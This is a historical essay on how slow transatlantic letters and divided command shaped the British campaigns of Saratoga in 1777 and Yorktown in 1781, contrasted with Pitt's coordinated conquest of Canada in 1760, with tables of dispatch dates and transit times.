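Germain's letter of 18 May took 90 days and reached Howe at the entrance to Chesapeake Bay. At 48 days, the median for the New York packets that year, it would have reached him on 5 July, while he was still loading his ships. He might not have changed his plan, since Germain had approved it in the letter. But he could have replied at once that he could not take Philadelphia and also help Burgoyne, which would have exposed a contradiction that Germain had created and the delay kept hidden. If letters had been instant, he and Germain could have had that argument in April, and Germain would have had to choose between the two aims or knowingly take the risk.

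Delay did more direct harm in August. Burgoyne told Germain on the 20th that if he had any latitude he would wait where he was, or go back to Fort Edward, where his supply route would be "perfectly secure". His previous letter had taken 56 days to reach London, and at that speed this one would have arrived on 15 October, two days before he surrendered. Willcox notes that Germain was alarmed to learn that Burgoyne felt compelled to go on. If Germain had read the letter the day it was written, he would presumably have told Burgoyne he was free to wait, which would not have taken Albany but might well have saved the army.

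London was also waiting for news of Howe. His letter of 16 July arrived on 22 August, and the next one did not arrive until 28 October, after a slow voyage by the packet Swallow. For more than two months, Germain did not know whether Howe had landed, and he complained that Howe had neglected to write.

### Burgoyne's reading of his orders

In his letter to Carleton, Germain let Burgoyne act "as exigencies may require" until he received orders from Howe, but said Burgoyne must never lose sight of the junction with Howe as his principal object. The passage did not cover what to do if pursuing the junction became too dangerous. Burgoyne decided that the junction came first. In August he called his orders "positive" and said they required him to force a junction.

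Willcox calls Burgoyne's strict reading of his orders peculiar. He thinks the government almost certainly intended to leave Burgoyne some latitude, and that Burgoyne hid behind his orders after he had surrendered. But Burgoyne already regretted his lack of latitude on 11 July, when he was winning and wanted to invade New England, so he did not invent the excuse after his defeat. He had asked for that option in February, and Germain had left it out of the orders. Burgoyne could reasonably conclude that Germain wanted him to go to Albany and nowhere else, though he had less reason to conclude that he could not pause on the way.

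Howe's letter of 17 July did not help. Howe told Burgoyne that he was going to Pennsylvania, but he also discussed what Burgoyne should do "after your arrival at Albany", as if Burgoyne were certain to get there. He promised to relieve Burgoyne if Washington went north and Burgoyne could hold him off. Washington went south, so the promise never applied, but Burgoyne later said he had taken it as a sign that Howe intended to cooperate.

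Burgoyne had other reasons to advance. He feared that if he delayed, winter and the enemy would close his line of retreat, and he thought he could fortify Albany and wait there for Howe. He later argued that the government had always meant to risk his army, and that losing it was better than letting the Americans opposite him join Washington. The Clements Library's *William Howe Goes His Own Way* suggests personal ambition, professional honour and faith in British soldiers as explanations. Burgoyne had lobbied for the command, and would have had little to show for it if he had stopped thirty miles from Albany. But in his letter of 20 August he sounds more like a worried man asking for permission to stop than one determined to win glory.

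### Howe's preference for Philadelphia

Howe had a military reason to attack Philadelphia. He thought that the surest way to win was to defeat Washington's regular army, and that Washington would have to fight for the city where Congress met. In New England, Washington could avoid battle and draw on the strongest militia in America. To advance up the Hudson, Howe would have had to attack the Highland forts while Washington's whole army defended them, which might have taken the entire campaign season. Clinton later captured the forts with a much smaller force, but by then Washington was in Pennsylvania.

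Howe also claimed that he had given Burgoyne the best possible help by drawing Washington south. This was partly true, but Burgoyne complained that because no one was threatening the Highlands, the American commander there had sent two brigades to the army facing Burgoyne. Howe could have threatened the forts there for a few weeks before going to Philadelphia, or left Clinton enough men to do it. He also waited 76 days after receiving Germain's approval before he sailed, partly because he spent June trying to tempt Washington into a battle in New Jersey.

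There is little sign that Howe planned to come back in time. American Heritage describes a general hope that he could take Philadelphia and return up the Hudson, but Willcox found no evidence that Howe himself expected to. Howe also had a personal reason not to join Burgoyne. In 1779 he said that if he had gone north, his enemies would have accused him of trying to steal Burgoyne's glory.

Howe, however, had repeatedly told Germain that he wanted to attack Philadelphia, and Germain had agreed. An agent who states his aim and gets approval for it is not deceiving his principal, even if he shows little interest in the principal's other project.

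### Whom historians blame

Historians have tended to blame one of the three men. In 1936 Troyer Anderson wrote what Willcox calls the fullest defence of Howe, although even Anderson found Howe's slowness hard to excuse. Jane Clark had been less favourable to Howe in 1930. She relied partly on a dispatch of 19 April 1777 in which Germain told him that some of St Leger's men would come down the Mohawk "and join your army". She took this to mean that Germain expected Howe's army to be at Albany. Willcox doubts that Germain expected anything so definite, and the wording does not prove that he did, because St Leger's men would have come under Howe's command wherever Howe was.

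Alan Valentine's *Lord George Germain* (1962) blamed the minister entirely. Valentine argued that the plan to control the Hudson could never have worked, and that Burgoyne's inflexible orders turned a bad plan into a disaster. Willcox rejected both points. He argued that the Americans evidently thought losing the river would be dangerous, because they later fortified West Point, on the Hudson. He also thought Burgoyne's determination mattered much more than his orders.

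Willcox spread the blame, calling the planning of 1777 the worst British blunder of the war because it left three armies isolated from one another while the Americans could gather against whichever they chose. More recent accounts agree that there was no common plan. The foreword to Clay's *Staff Ride Handbook for the Saratoga Campaign* (2018), written for American officers, blames the British high command for failing to give its generals a coherent strategy. The Clements Library faults Howe and Burgoyne, but also holds Germain responsible for unclear orders and for approving two campaigns that did not fit together.

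The dates of the letters support this last view. Germain and the king had seen both plans by early March and could have made either general change his plan. Germain was the minister in charge of both commands, so it was his job to notice that the plans conflicted. Howe and Burgoyne both made matters worse, but each had a letter from Germain that seemed to support what he was doing.

Carleton blamed distance. On 12 November he wrote to Burgoyne that he hoped the defeat would stop ministers from "pretending to direct operations of war" three thousand miles away. He also had a grievance, since Germain had taken the command from him. His criticism fits Burgoyne's situation in August, when orders from March no longer suited events on the Hudson. It fits the March decisions less well, because giving the generals more discretion would not have made them work together. Howe, the senior general on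 the spot, knew by June that Burgoyne was coming and still chose to sail the other way.

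## Why did the British command break down before Yorktown?

By 1781 the British armies in America had a single commander, Sir Henry Clinton, who had succeeded Howe in 1778 and was based in New York. His second in command, Charles, Earl Cornwallis, led the army in the south. Letters between them usually took a week or two, far less than letters from London, but the two men still misunderstood each other throughout the summer. Cornwallis surrendered his army at Yorktown, Virginia, on 19 October, the same day the force meant to rescue him left New York.

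### Who could give orders to whom

Lord George Germain, still American Secretary, sent Clinton the king's orders, and Clinton commanded Cornwallis. None of the generals commanded the navy, so Clinton had to ask the admiral at New York for ships. From July 1781 that admiral was Thomas Graves. Britain's Caribbean fleet, under Sir George Rodney, had its own orders.

Clinton and Cornwallis had once been friends. In August 1779 Clinton asked Germain for permission to resign, and both men expected Cornwallis to succeed him. They waited seven months to learn that the king had refused. According to *The Troubled Relationship Between Clinton and Cornwallis* (Ferling, 2021), the disappointed Cornwallis then asked Clinton to stop consulting him. Clinton came to suspect, without credible evidence, that Cornwallis was scheming against him in London.

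After the British captured Charleston, South Carolina, in May 1780, Clinton returned to New York and left Cornwallis in command. He told Cornwallis to secure South Carolina first, and to invade North Carolina only if he could do so safely. Otherwise he let Cornwallis use his own judgment, which was sensible because letters between them could take a month. One that Cornwallis wrote on 30 June 1780 did not reach Clinton until 1 August. The two did not meet again until after Yorktown.

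Cornwallis also wrote directly to Germain, which was faster than sending letters from Charleston to London through New York. But it let Germain form his own view of the southern war from Cornwallis's flattering reports. Between late January and mid-March 1781, Cornwallis wrote to Germain three times as often as to Clinton, describing rapid marches and daring river crossings. Germain already thought Clinton too cautious. Cornwallis told Clinton much less. After the Americans destroyed most of a British detachment at Cowpens in January, he reported less than half the losses to Clinton, then did not write to him again for 82 days.

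Clinton was angry but said little to Cornwallis about it, because he believed that Germain favoured Cornwallis. Germain confirmed this on 6 June, when he told Clinton he was "well pleased" to find that Cornwallis shared his own view about Virginia.

### The march into Virginia

In March 1781 Cornwallis won a costly battle at Guilford Courthouse, in North Carolina, and took his exhausted army to Wilmington, on the coast. On 10 April he suggested to Clinton that the British make Virginia the main theater of the war, even if that meant giving up New York. Meanwhile his opponent, General Nathanael Greene, was marching into South Carolina. Rather than follow Greene, Cornwallis left Wilmington about 25 April with some 1,500 men and marched north to join a larger British force that Clinton had sent to Virginia under General William Phillips. He reached it at Petersburg on 20 May and took command,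 because Phillips had just died.

Clinton had not approved the march. Cornwallis later said that he could not have received orders in time, which Ferling calls disingenuous because a letter from New York could reach Wilmington in ten days. Clinton had Cornwallis's letter of 10 April by the 26th. If Clinton had replied that day by a fast ship, his orders would have arrived around 6 May, and Cornwallis would have had to wait about eleven days longer than he did.

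Cornwallis had some reason to think he could not wait. On 22 April he learned that Greene was approaching the British post at Camden, and he calculated that its fate would be decided before he could get there. That was a good reason not to go to Camden, but it did not make going to Virginia urgent. He also had not told Clinton on 10 April that he might go to Virginia himself. Clinton wrote afterwards that he would have tried to stop him if he had known.

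Some of Clinton's letters could have reached Cornwallis before he left Wilmington. In early March Clinton had written that a French squadron might be on its way to Chesapeake Bay, and he enclosed instructions to Phillips that allowed for part of the force there to return to New York. These papers were in Charleston by 7 April, more than two weeks before Cornwallis left, so the sea passage was not what kept them from him. Two ships from Charleston then stopped near Wilmington, but neither brought them. Cornwallis received only a summary saying that Phillips was in Virginia and under his orders, which he took as a sign that a serious campaign was planned there. Clinton's *Observations on Some Parts of the Answer of Earl Cornwallis* argues that the full papers would probably have prevented the march. They might at least have made Cornwallis hesitate.

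On 29 May Clinton wrote that he disapproved of Cornwallis's march into Virginia but that "what is done, cannot now be altered". He could have ordered Cornwallis back to South Carolina, but Ferling thinks he did not dare, because he believed Cornwallis was Germain's favourite. Clinton was also guessing at what Germain wanted, because his newest letter from London was 111 days old. He suspected that Cornwallis had given Germain the idea of conquering Virginia, but Cornwallis had not mentioned Virginia in his letters to Germain that winter, and Germain had been recommending the conquest since early in the year.

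### Clinton's orders of June and July

The two generals published most of these letters in 1783, when each was trying to blame the other. Most of the arrival dates come from *Cornwallis's Reply to Clinton's "Narrative"*, and others come from Saberton's *The Aborted Virginia Campaign and Its Aftermath, May to August 1781* (2020).

| Sent in 1781 | From and to | Received | Days | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
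| 2 May | Germain to Clinton | probably by early July | about 65 | Conquer from south to north; he is mortified that Clinton plans to withdraw troops from the Chesapeake |
| 29 May | Clinton to Cornwallis | 12 July | 44 | Disapproves of the march |
| 8 June | Clinton to Cornwallis | 12 July | 34 | Send 2,000 men, unless he needs them for an important operation |
| 11 June | Clinton to Cornwallis | 26 June | 15 | Take a healthy defensive post, such as Williamsburg or Yorktown, and send the troops he can spare |
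| 15 June | Clinton to Cornwallis | 26 June | 11 | Embark the troops immediately |
| 19 June | Clinton to Cornwallis | 12 July | 23 | A French fleet will probably come; keep enough men for a "respectable defensive" |
| 28 June | Clinton to Cornwallis | 8 July | 10 | Send the troops for a raid on Philadelphia |
| 30 June | Cornwallis to Clinton | 8 July | 8 | He cannot send them and also fortify Yorktown, so he is going to Portsmouth |
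| 11 July | Clinton to Cornwallis | 20 July | 9 | Stop the embarkation; fortify a harbour for large warships |
| 14 July | Germain to Clinton | September | at least 49 | Approves of Clinton's own plan |
| 26 July | Cornwallis to Clinton | 1 August | 6 | He will fortify Yorktown and Gloucester |
| 2 August | Clinton to Cornwallis | 19 November | 109 | Explains what the June and July letters meant |

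Most letters between Clinton and Cornwallis took two weeks or less. But a slow voyage by the warship *Charon* delayed several of Clinton's, so Cornwallis read the letters of 11 and 15 June before the earlier ones they referred to. Cornwallis, then at Williamsburg, a few miles from Yorktown, understood that New York was in danger and that Clinton needed 3,000 men at once.

The generals also disagreed about how many men Cornwallis had. Clinton thought he had about 7,000 and would keep at least 4,000 after sending 3,000 away. The monthly return in Cornwallis's pamphlet lists only 5,250 fit for duty on 1 July, and Cornwallis expected to have about 2,400 left. He thought that was too few to fortify Yorktown and Gloucester, which face each other across the York River, so he crossed the James River and made for Portsmouth to put the troops on ships. Clinton had no recent return, and on 8 July he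 asked for one every two weeks.

The move to Portsmouth astonished Clinton. On 26 May Cornwallis had told him that Portsmouth was unhealthy and that he was inclined to think well of Yorktown as a harbour. Cornwallis then did not write for five weeks. Clinton assumed Cornwallis was fortifying Yorktown, but Cornwallis had been chasing the Marquis de Lafayette's small American army and destroying supplies beyond Richmond.

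If letters had arrived instantly, one question about numbers would have exposed the mistake and cleared up much of this, but Clinton's orders would still have been inconsistent. "Clarity was not Clinton's hallmark," Saberton writes. Clinton insisted that he had wanted Cornwallis to secure a defensive post first and then send whatever troops were left over. His letter of 11 June supports this, but four days later he asked for the troops immediately, assuming that Cornwallis had finished what he was doing. By 28 June he wanted them for Philadelphia and seemed to have forgotten the threat to New York.

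Cornwallis was preparing the Philadelphia expedition when, at one in the morning on 20 July, he received Clinton's order to stop. Clinton had consulted Graves, who wanted a harbour in the Chesapeake for the largest warships. Saberton thinks that Germain's letter of 2 May may also have influenced Clinton. Germain allowed him to withdraw troops in the unhealthy summer months only for operations north of the Delaware River, and Philadelphia is on the other side of the river.

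Germain was objecting to the instructions that Clinton had given Phillips on 10 March. His objection probably reached Clinton nearly four months after those instructions, so throughout June Clinton was asking for troops that Germain had already written telling him to leave in Virginia. But the objection cannot fully explain the change in July, because Clinton still told Cornwallis on 11 July to send every man he did not need for defence, and repeated the request on 11 August. On 27 August he finally wrote that Cornwallis should keep them all.

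### Why Yorktown?

In July Clinton suggested Old Point Comfort, at the mouth of the James, as the site for a naval base. Cornwallis examined it with his engineer and the captains of the ships there, and they agreed that guns on the point could not protect the anchorage. He chose Yorktown and Gloucester instead, because they formed the only harbour he knew of that could shelter large warships, and landed there on 1 and 2 August. On 22 August, having already lost about five weeks to the detour to Portsmouth, he reported that Yorktown needed at least six more weeks of work.

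Clinton later blamed Cornwallis for the choice and wrote that he had never had "the least hint" before October that the ground was bad. That is hard to accept, because Cornwallis repeated in his letter of 26 July that in June he had thought Yorktown and Gloucester would be "dangerous defensive posts". Clinton had this letter by 1 August and did not object. But Cornwallis did not press the point much either, since on 22 August he called his engineer's plan judicious.

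Clinton wrote a long reply on 2 August, mostly about what he had meant in June, and entrusted it to General Alexander Leslie. Leslie was still waiting to sail when the French fleet arrived at the end of the month. Cornwallis received the reply in New York on 19 November, by then a paroled prisoner. A runner had carried Clinton's short coded letter of 11 August to Cornwallis in five days, so Clinton could have sent his explanation much sooner the same way.

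Both generals knew that any base on the Chesapeake depended on the navy. Clinton had told Cornwallis on 29 May that operations there would be safe only while Britain was superior at sea. He had asked Germain in April for early warning if that was likely to change, because not knowing "might be most fatal". Germain replied several times that Rodney would follow the French admiral, the Comte de Grasse, if he sailed north from the Caribbean. Clinton printed these promises one after another in *The Narrative of Lieutenant-General Sir Henry Clinton, K.B.* In the last, dated 25 September, twenty days after the British had lost their superiority at sea, Germain wrote that he trusted it would be preserved.

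### The battle and the relief that came too late

Rodney went home ill and sent Admiral Samuel Hood north with 14 ships of the line, the large warships that fought in the main battle line. On 25 August, as he was about to check the Chesapeake for French ships, Hood wrote to Clinton that his squadron could "defeat any designs of the enemy", whatever de Grasse brought. He found none and reached New York on the 28th. De Grasse arrived in the Chesapeake a day or two later with twice as many ships as Hood.

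Graves took command of the combined British fleet and sailed south. On 5 September his 19 ships of the line fought 24 of de Grasse's off the Virginia Capes, at the mouth of the bay. Neither side sank a ship, but the French damaged several British ships badly. While the fleets stayed at sea for several days, a smaller French squadron under the Comte de Barras slipped into the bay with siege guns from Rhode Island. Its arrival gave de Grasse 36 ships of the line. Graves went back to New York for repairs and left the French in control of the bay.

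Clinton wrote to Cornwallis on 2 and 6 September, promising help. Cornwallis received the letters in the middle of the month (he dated their arrival two days later than Clinton did). On 24 September a council of admirals and generals in New York hoped that a relief fleet could leave around 5 October. Clinton wrote to Cornwallis that day, and Cornwallis had the letter by the evening of the 29th. It gave him "the greatest satisfaction", and that night he withdrew from his outer position into the main works. Clinton had written again on 25 September to warn that accidents might delay the fleet a little, but that letter did not arrive until 2 October.

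The letter of 24 September was as quick as anyone could have hoped, but its forecast was wrong by two weeks. The allies opened fire on 9 October, and on the 15th Cornwallis reported that he was "in ruined works, in a bad position". He tried to move his men across the river the next night, but a storm scattered the boats. He offered to surrender on the 17th and signed the terms on the 19th. Clinton's fleet left New York that day, though Ferling dates its departure to the 20th. Even if it had arrived in time, it would have been the weaker fleet. Clinton counted 27 British ships, two of them too small for the battle line, against 36 French.

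### How the allies reached the same place

Three men directed the allied campaign. George Washington commanded the American army, the Comte de Rochambeau the French army that had landed in Rhode Island, and de Grasse the French fleet in the Caribbean. Rochambeau had orders to serve under Washington, but neither could command de Grasse. The allied command was at least as divided as the British one, and its messages took longer to arrive than most between Clinton and Cornwallis.

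In May Washington and Rochambeau met at Wethersfield, Connecticut, and agreed to threaten New York. Rochambeau then wrote to de Grasse that the French fleet could come to either New York or the Chesapeake, and made clear that he preferred the Chesapeake. De Grasse received the letters at Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) in July and replied on the 28th that he was going to the Chesapeake. Washington got the news on 14 August, about two months after Rochambeau sent the last of his letters.

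The allies needed few letters because much of the timing depended on the season. Hurricanes made the Caribbean dangerous in late summer, so both sides expected large fleets to move north then. De Grasse also had to return for operations with the Spanish, and he told the allies he could stay only until the middle of October. Washington therefore knew when the fleet would come and when it would leave.

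De Grasse also had the discretion to choose where to go and how large a force to bring. He brought about 3,000 soldiers and almost his entire fleet, and made a merchant convoy wait for its escort to France. Rodney, by contrast, had divided his ships. If de Grasse had needed permission from Paris for each of these decisions, the season would have ended before he received it.

Meanwhile Washington and Rochambeau had not committed their armies. During July and August they tested the defences of New York and, according to Age of Revolution's *The Virginia Capes*, found them too strong. When Washington heard from de Grasse on 14 August, he gave up the attack he had wanted to make on New York. The French army and part of his own set off five days later. According to an account from the University of Virginia Press, they could have turned to Charleston if Cornwallis had escaped.

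The plan also allowed the forces to arrive on different days. De Grasse could wait in a sheltered bay, which the Armada could not do off Calais. Lafayette was already in Virginia to stop Cornwallis from leaving by land. After de Grasse's letter arrived, each force only had to reach the Chesapeake.

Washington could also talk to his partners in person, whereas Clinton and Cornwallis had not met for more than a year. On 18 September he went aboard de Grasse's flagship and persuaded him to stay until the end of October. A few days later de Grasse heard that British reinforcements had arrived, and wanted to put to sea. In a letter of 26 September, which Clinton later printed, Washington told him that he might have to disband his army for lack of food if the fleet left, and suggested that de Grasse could at least cruise within sight of the capes. De Grasse stayed in the bay, but nobody in America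 could have stopped him from using his discretion to leave.

The allies were also very lucky. De Grasse chose the Chesapeake before Cornwallis had landed at Yorktown, so he could not have planned to trap him there. Hood reached the bay first and found no French fleet there. Barras could easily have met the British fleet on his way south. French fleets and American armies had tried to work together at Newport in 1778 and at Savannah in 1779, and had failed both times.

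Some of the allies' luck came from British mistakes. In August Clinton learned that the French had left their siege guns at Providence, Rhode Island, guarded by little more than militia, and proposed a raid. Graves agreed, but two of his ships needed repairs and were still not ready on the 28th, when Clinton heard that Barras had already sailed. Clinton also misread Washington's march, partly because Washington made a feint towards Staten Island. On 27 August Clinton thought that the Americans might be taking up a defensive position in New Jersey. He had correctly reasoned that Washington would not go to Virginia unless the French controlled Chesapeake Bay, but he trusted assurances that they would not control it.

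### The quarrel of 1783

The day after the surrender, Cornwallis wrote to Clinton that he had never liked Yorktown. He said he would have tried to escape, or attacked the allies in the open, if Clinton had not promised to relieve him. Clinton unwisely sent this letter to London with his own report, and it was printed there without his answer. Cornwallis came home in January 1782 to a hero's welcome. The king told each general privately that he did not blame him.

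Clinton published his *Narrative* in January 1783, and Cornwallis replied within a month. Clinton's *Observations* followed in April. An anonymous writer, "Themistocles", also published a defence of Cornwallis, which some bibliographers have attributed to Cornwallis himself. Ferling thinks Clinton had the stronger case, but by then the public wanted to forget the war.

Clinton and Cornwallis argued largely about how much discretion Cornwallis had. Clinton wrote that he had left Cornwallis "as free as air" in Virginia. Cornwallis replied that at Yorktown he had not had "the smallest particle of discretionary power". Clinton reasonably answered that since Cornwallis had left for Virginia in April on his own judgement, without waiting for dispatches he knew were coming, he could have left Yorktown the same way. According to Ferling, Cornwallis had also decided against an escape by 8 September,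 a week before he knew that Clinton was sending help. Even then an escape was unlikely to succeed, because he would have had to fight past Lafayette and then march hundreds of miles through hostile country.

Historians still disagree about which general was more to blame. Ferling mostly supports Clinton, and accuses Cornwallis of disobeying orders and lying in his reports. Saberton, who edited Cornwallis's papers, puts more weight on Clinton's confusing instructions. Willcox, Clinton's biographer, subtitled an article on the campaign "A Study in Divided Command". The letters support both Ferling's and Saberton's criticisms, since Cornwallis chose to go to Virginia and Clinton then gave him three different tasks in five weeks.

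Germain has fewer defenders. According to Ferling, he got his belief that the rebellion was collapsing from loyalists who wanted Britain to keep fighting. Clinton blamed the lack of a fleet, "and perhaps" that alone. The navy was short of ships after France and Spain entered the war, but EncycloSearch's *Yorktown Campaign* also mentions tactical mistakes by its commanders. If Graves had held the bay, Cornwallis would probably have escaped defeat despite his bad position and half-finished fortifications.

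Clinton could have overruled Cornwallis before the French came, but he thought Germain would take Cornwallis's side. On 14 July Germain wrote that he and the king entirely approved of Clinton's plan, and that Cornwallis would surely see how reasonable it was. Clinton received the letter in September, when de Grasse was already in the Chesapeake.

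## How did Britain win the Seven Years' War across the same ocean?

In September 1760, twenty-one years before Yorktown, three British armies converged on Montreal and completed the conquest of French Canada. They had set out from Quebec, Lake Champlain and Lake Ontario and, by their commander's account, arrived on three successive days. William Pitt, the secretary of state who directed the war from London, had signed the campaign's orders in January. They took 44 days to reach New York, not much less than the 54 days that Germain's letter of 14 January 1777 took to reach Howe.

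### Orders sent in winter

Pitt took office in December 1756, in the first year of the declared war with France. *Correspondence of William Pitt* (Kimball, 1906) prints 493 letters between Pitt and the governors and commanders in America and the West Indies. From the end of 1757, Pitt wrote his main orders in December or early January and asked for the campaign to begin by 1 May. If a letter took two months to cross the Atlantic, the colonies still had two months to vote money and raise men.

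On 30 December 1757 Pitt's office sent a large batch of letters to America. MosaicNC's *List of Dispatches, for America, sent from Mr. Secretary Pitt's Office* names the governments of fourteen colonies among the recipients. Pitt recalled the commander in chief, Lord Loudoun, and replaced him with General James Abercromby. Pitt assigned about 14,000 troops to besiege Louisbourg, the French fortress near the mouth of the St Lawrence River, and in January he chose Jeffery Amherst to command them. Abercromby was to invade Canada by way of Lake Champlain, and General John Forbes was to attack the French farther south. Abercromby also received copies of Pitt's requests to the governors, so he knew what help to expect.

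Pitt needed the colonial assemblies to agree to raise troops. He told the northern governors that their colonies could supply at least 20,000 men, but set no quotas. The king would provide weapons, tents, food and boats, and the colonies would recruit, clothe and pay the men. Pitt promised to recommend that Parliament compensate the colonies according to their "active Vigour and strenuous Efforts". Parliament voted £200,000 for this in April 1759.

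This promise eased a principal-agent problem. Pitt could not know how many men Massachusetts could spare, and its assembly had reason to give a low figure. If repayment depended on effort, the assembly had a reason to raise more men, provided it believed the money would come. In December 1758 Governor Thomas Pownall of Massachusetts thanked Pitt for £27,380 towards the costs of 1756. He warned that recruiting for 1759 would suffer if the money did not reach the colony's treasury. The offer did not work everywhere. In 1758 the two houses of Maryland's legislature could not agree on a bill to pay for troops.

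Pitt also tried to make the army, the navy and the colonies work together. According to MosaicNC's *Circular to the Governors in North America*, he told governors in February 1757 to ask Admiral Francis Holburne for any naval help they needed and to keep him informed. Pitt wrote to both the general and the admiral about the 1758 attack on Louisbourg. In June 1760 he sent Amherst a copy of his instructions to Lord Colville, who commanded the ships at Quebec.

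Pitt gave detailed orders about matters he could settle in London, such as which regiments would go to Louisbourg and who would supervise the building of boats. He let Abercromby decide whether to attack Montreal, Quebec or both, and whether to divide his army, because those choices depended on circumstances "not to be known here".

A cautious general could still lose time by asking permission. In July 1758 Abercromby thought the army needed two strong forts, one at Lake George and one on the route from the Mohawk River to Lake Ontario. He doubted that his instructions let him build them, so he put up some blockhouses and wrote to London. Pitt signed the permission on 9 December, 150 days after Abercromby dated his letter, and it then had to cross the ocean.

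### Failures and successes from 1757 to 1759

The first attempt on Louisbourg, in 1757, failed before anyone landed. Loudoun reached Halifax, in Nova Scotia, with troops from New York on 30 June, and Holburne arrived from Britain on 10 July. They were not ready to sail until 4 August, when they learned that three French squadrons were already at Louisbourg. Kimball puts the French strength at 22 ships of the line, but when Holburne later looked into the harbour, he counted 22 warships, only 17 of them ships of the line. Loudoun gave up and returned to New York. While he was away, the French captured Fort William Henry, on Lake George.

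Pitt wrote to Holburne about the French fleet on 7 July, but the letter could hardly have arrived before 4 August. A faster warning might have spared Loudoun a wasted month, but the French ships would still have been there, because the expedition's late start had given them time to gather.

Pitt wanted the siege of Louisbourg to begin as early as 20 April 1758. Admiral Edward Boscawen left England on 19 February with 23 ships of the line but did not report his arrival at Halifax until 10 May. Amherst's troops landed in June and took the fortress in late July.

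Abercromby's army was also late and still gathering at Fort Edward at the end of June. On 8 July he sent his infantry against a log breastwork at Ticonderoga without waiting for his artillery, and lost nearly 2,000 men. According to Kimball, Pitt had not wanted Abercromby as commander but could not pass him over. Pitt had placed his hopes in the second in command, Lord Howe, the elder brother of the general who commanded in 1777, but Howe died in a skirmish two days before the battle. Instant communication would not have helped, because Abercromby made his mistake on the spot and within a day.

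The commanders in America began to repair the damage themselves. Amherst knew about the defeat by 10 August and took troops from Louisbourg to Boston. He was marching to join Abercromby on 18 September, the day Pitt signed the letters that recalled Abercromby and gave Amherst his command. Colonel John Bradstreet had meanwhile captured the French fort at Cadaraqui, on Lake Ontario. In November Forbes took Fort Duquesne, on the site of Pittsburgh.

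The plan for 1759 used four armies. General James Wolfe went up the St Lawrence with a fleet to attack Quebec. Amherst took 11,000 men down Lake George and Lake Champlain, and John Prideaux attacked Fort Niagara. Both these armies were ultimately supposed to reach Montreal, according to Clements Library's *Case 2*. John Stanwix was to support Prideaux from the Ohio.

Amherst took Ticonderoga and Crown Point by early August, but armed French vessels still controlled Lake Champlain. He had to build ships, which were not ready until 11 October. He set out that evening and drove three of the French vessels into a bay, where their crews sank them or ran them aground. Contrary winds and the late season then forced him back.

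Wolfe had already won at Quebec, on 13 September, and had died in the battle. He and Amherst had received little news of each other because French forces held the country between them. The French had beaten off Wolfe's attack of 31 July, and Clements Library's *Case 10* describes him that summer as seriously ill and increasingly at odds with his three brigadiers. With faster news he could at least have stopped hoping for Amherst to arrive, but Amherst needed ships more than faster news.

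*Plan of the Campaign*, from Tobias Smollett's eighteenth-century history of England, suggests that Amherst could have avoided the problem by leaving two or three regiments to guard New York and sailing to Quebec with Wolfe. Smollett admitted that even the combined army would have been too small to surround the city and also hold off the French army outside it. His plan would have needed fewer messages, but it would also have freed the French troops watching Amherst to go to Quebec.

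### The road to Montreal

In his orders of 7 January 1760, Pitt asked the colonies for men "to reduce Montreal & all other posts belonging to the French", according to The Raab Collection's *Taking Canada and Winning the French and Indian War*. He let Amherst choose whether to invade by one route or several, but told him to look after Quebec and keep its governor, James Murray, informed.

| Date in 1760 | Event | Days since Pitt signed |
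|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Pitt signs the orders in London | 0 |
| 20 February | The orders reach Amherst in New York | 44 |
| 21 February | Amherst forwards Pitt's requests to governors | 45 |
| 9 July | Amherst reaches Oswego, on Lake Ontario | 184 |
| 10 August | He starts for Montreal | 216 |
| 6–8 September | The three armies arrive at Montreal | 243–245 |
| 8 September | The French governor surrenders Canada | 245 |
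| 5 October | The news reaches London | 272 |

*Amherst to Sharpe*, a letter to the governor of Maryland, gives the date of receipt, and most of the later dates come from dispatches that The London Gazette printed on 6 October. The Atlantic crossing took only a small part of the time between order and execution. Amherst needed far longer to assemble men, boats and supplies. The colonies had promised about 20,000 men, but only about four-fifths turned up, many of them late.

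Before the campaign could start, the British nearly lost Quebec. They had left about 7,000 men there in the autumn, but cold and scurvy had reduced the garrison to barely 3,000 fit men by April. The French commander, the Chevalier de Lévis, came down from Montreal with more than 7,000. Murray attacked him outside the walls on 28 April, lost about a thousand men and retreated into the city.

The siege would probably be decided by whichever side's ships came up the river first. A British frigate arrived on 9 May, and a week later a British squadron destroyed Lévis's ships. He withdrew that night and abandoned his siege guns. A French relief convoy reached the mouth of the St Lawrence in mid-May, but found that the British were already ahead of it and hid in the Bay of Chaleurs. Captain John Byron found the convoy there in July and destroyed it.

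Pitt wrote to Amherst on 20 June, soon after the news of Murray's defeat reached London. The siege of Quebec had ended a month earlier, and the letter did not reach Amherst until 30 August. This delay did no harm because the government had prepared before the crisis. Colville's squadron had spent the winter at Halifax, and another had left England in early spring with supplies for Quebec. When Murray sent for help, Amherst also ordered troops from Louisbourg to join Murray.

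### Three armies, one town

Amherst decided to advance by three routes. According to HistoryNet, he led about 10,000 men down the St Lawrence from Lake Ontario, Murray led 4,000 up the river from Quebec, and Colonel William Haviland led 3,400 by the Lake Champlain route. Amherst's route was the longest and most dangerous, but it kept the French from retreating west to the Great Lakes and continuing the war there. The French hoped to hold out until the governments in Europe made peace, according to Parks Canada's *The campaign of 1760*.

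Murray left Quebec in July. He passed the French positions along the river without stopping to attack them, keeping his boats near the opposite bank, out of range of their guns. On 24 August he was at Contrecoeur, nine leagues from Montreal, and wrote to Pitt that he had "no Tidings of General Amherst". He wrote that success was certain if Amherst came, but that otherwise he would be cautious and treat the protection of Quebec as his main task. He had already arranged to strengthen two posts on the way back where 2,000 of his men could spend the winter, an alternative that Medina Sidonia did not have when he anchored off Calais.

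Amherst was then about to capture Fort Lévis, on an island in the upper St Lawrence. He had surrounded it on 18 August, and it surrendered on the 25th. He spent five days repairing the fort and his boats, then set off through the rapids on the 31st. In the worst stretch, on 4 September, 84 men drowned and he lost 46 of the army's flat-bottomed boats, with some of his guns and stores. On the 6th he landed on the island of Montreal and marched to the town. Murray landed on the other side of the town the next day. Haviland, who had taken the island fort of Isle aux Noix after the French abandoned it, reached the opposite bank of the river on the 8th.

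The armies arrived almost together mainly because Murray waited. He had been within reach of Montreal for two weeks, and the plan did not require him to attack on a particular day. He had a fleet to carry and supply his men, so they could stay on the river or go home, whereas Parma's troops could not stay in their boats for even a few days.

The three columns also helped each other without exchanging letters. Murray wrote that Lévis had spent a month watching him with most of the French army, which left fewer soldiers to stop Amherst in the rapids. Haviland and Murray made contact on 3 September. Once they had joined forces, Lévis could no longer attack either separately.

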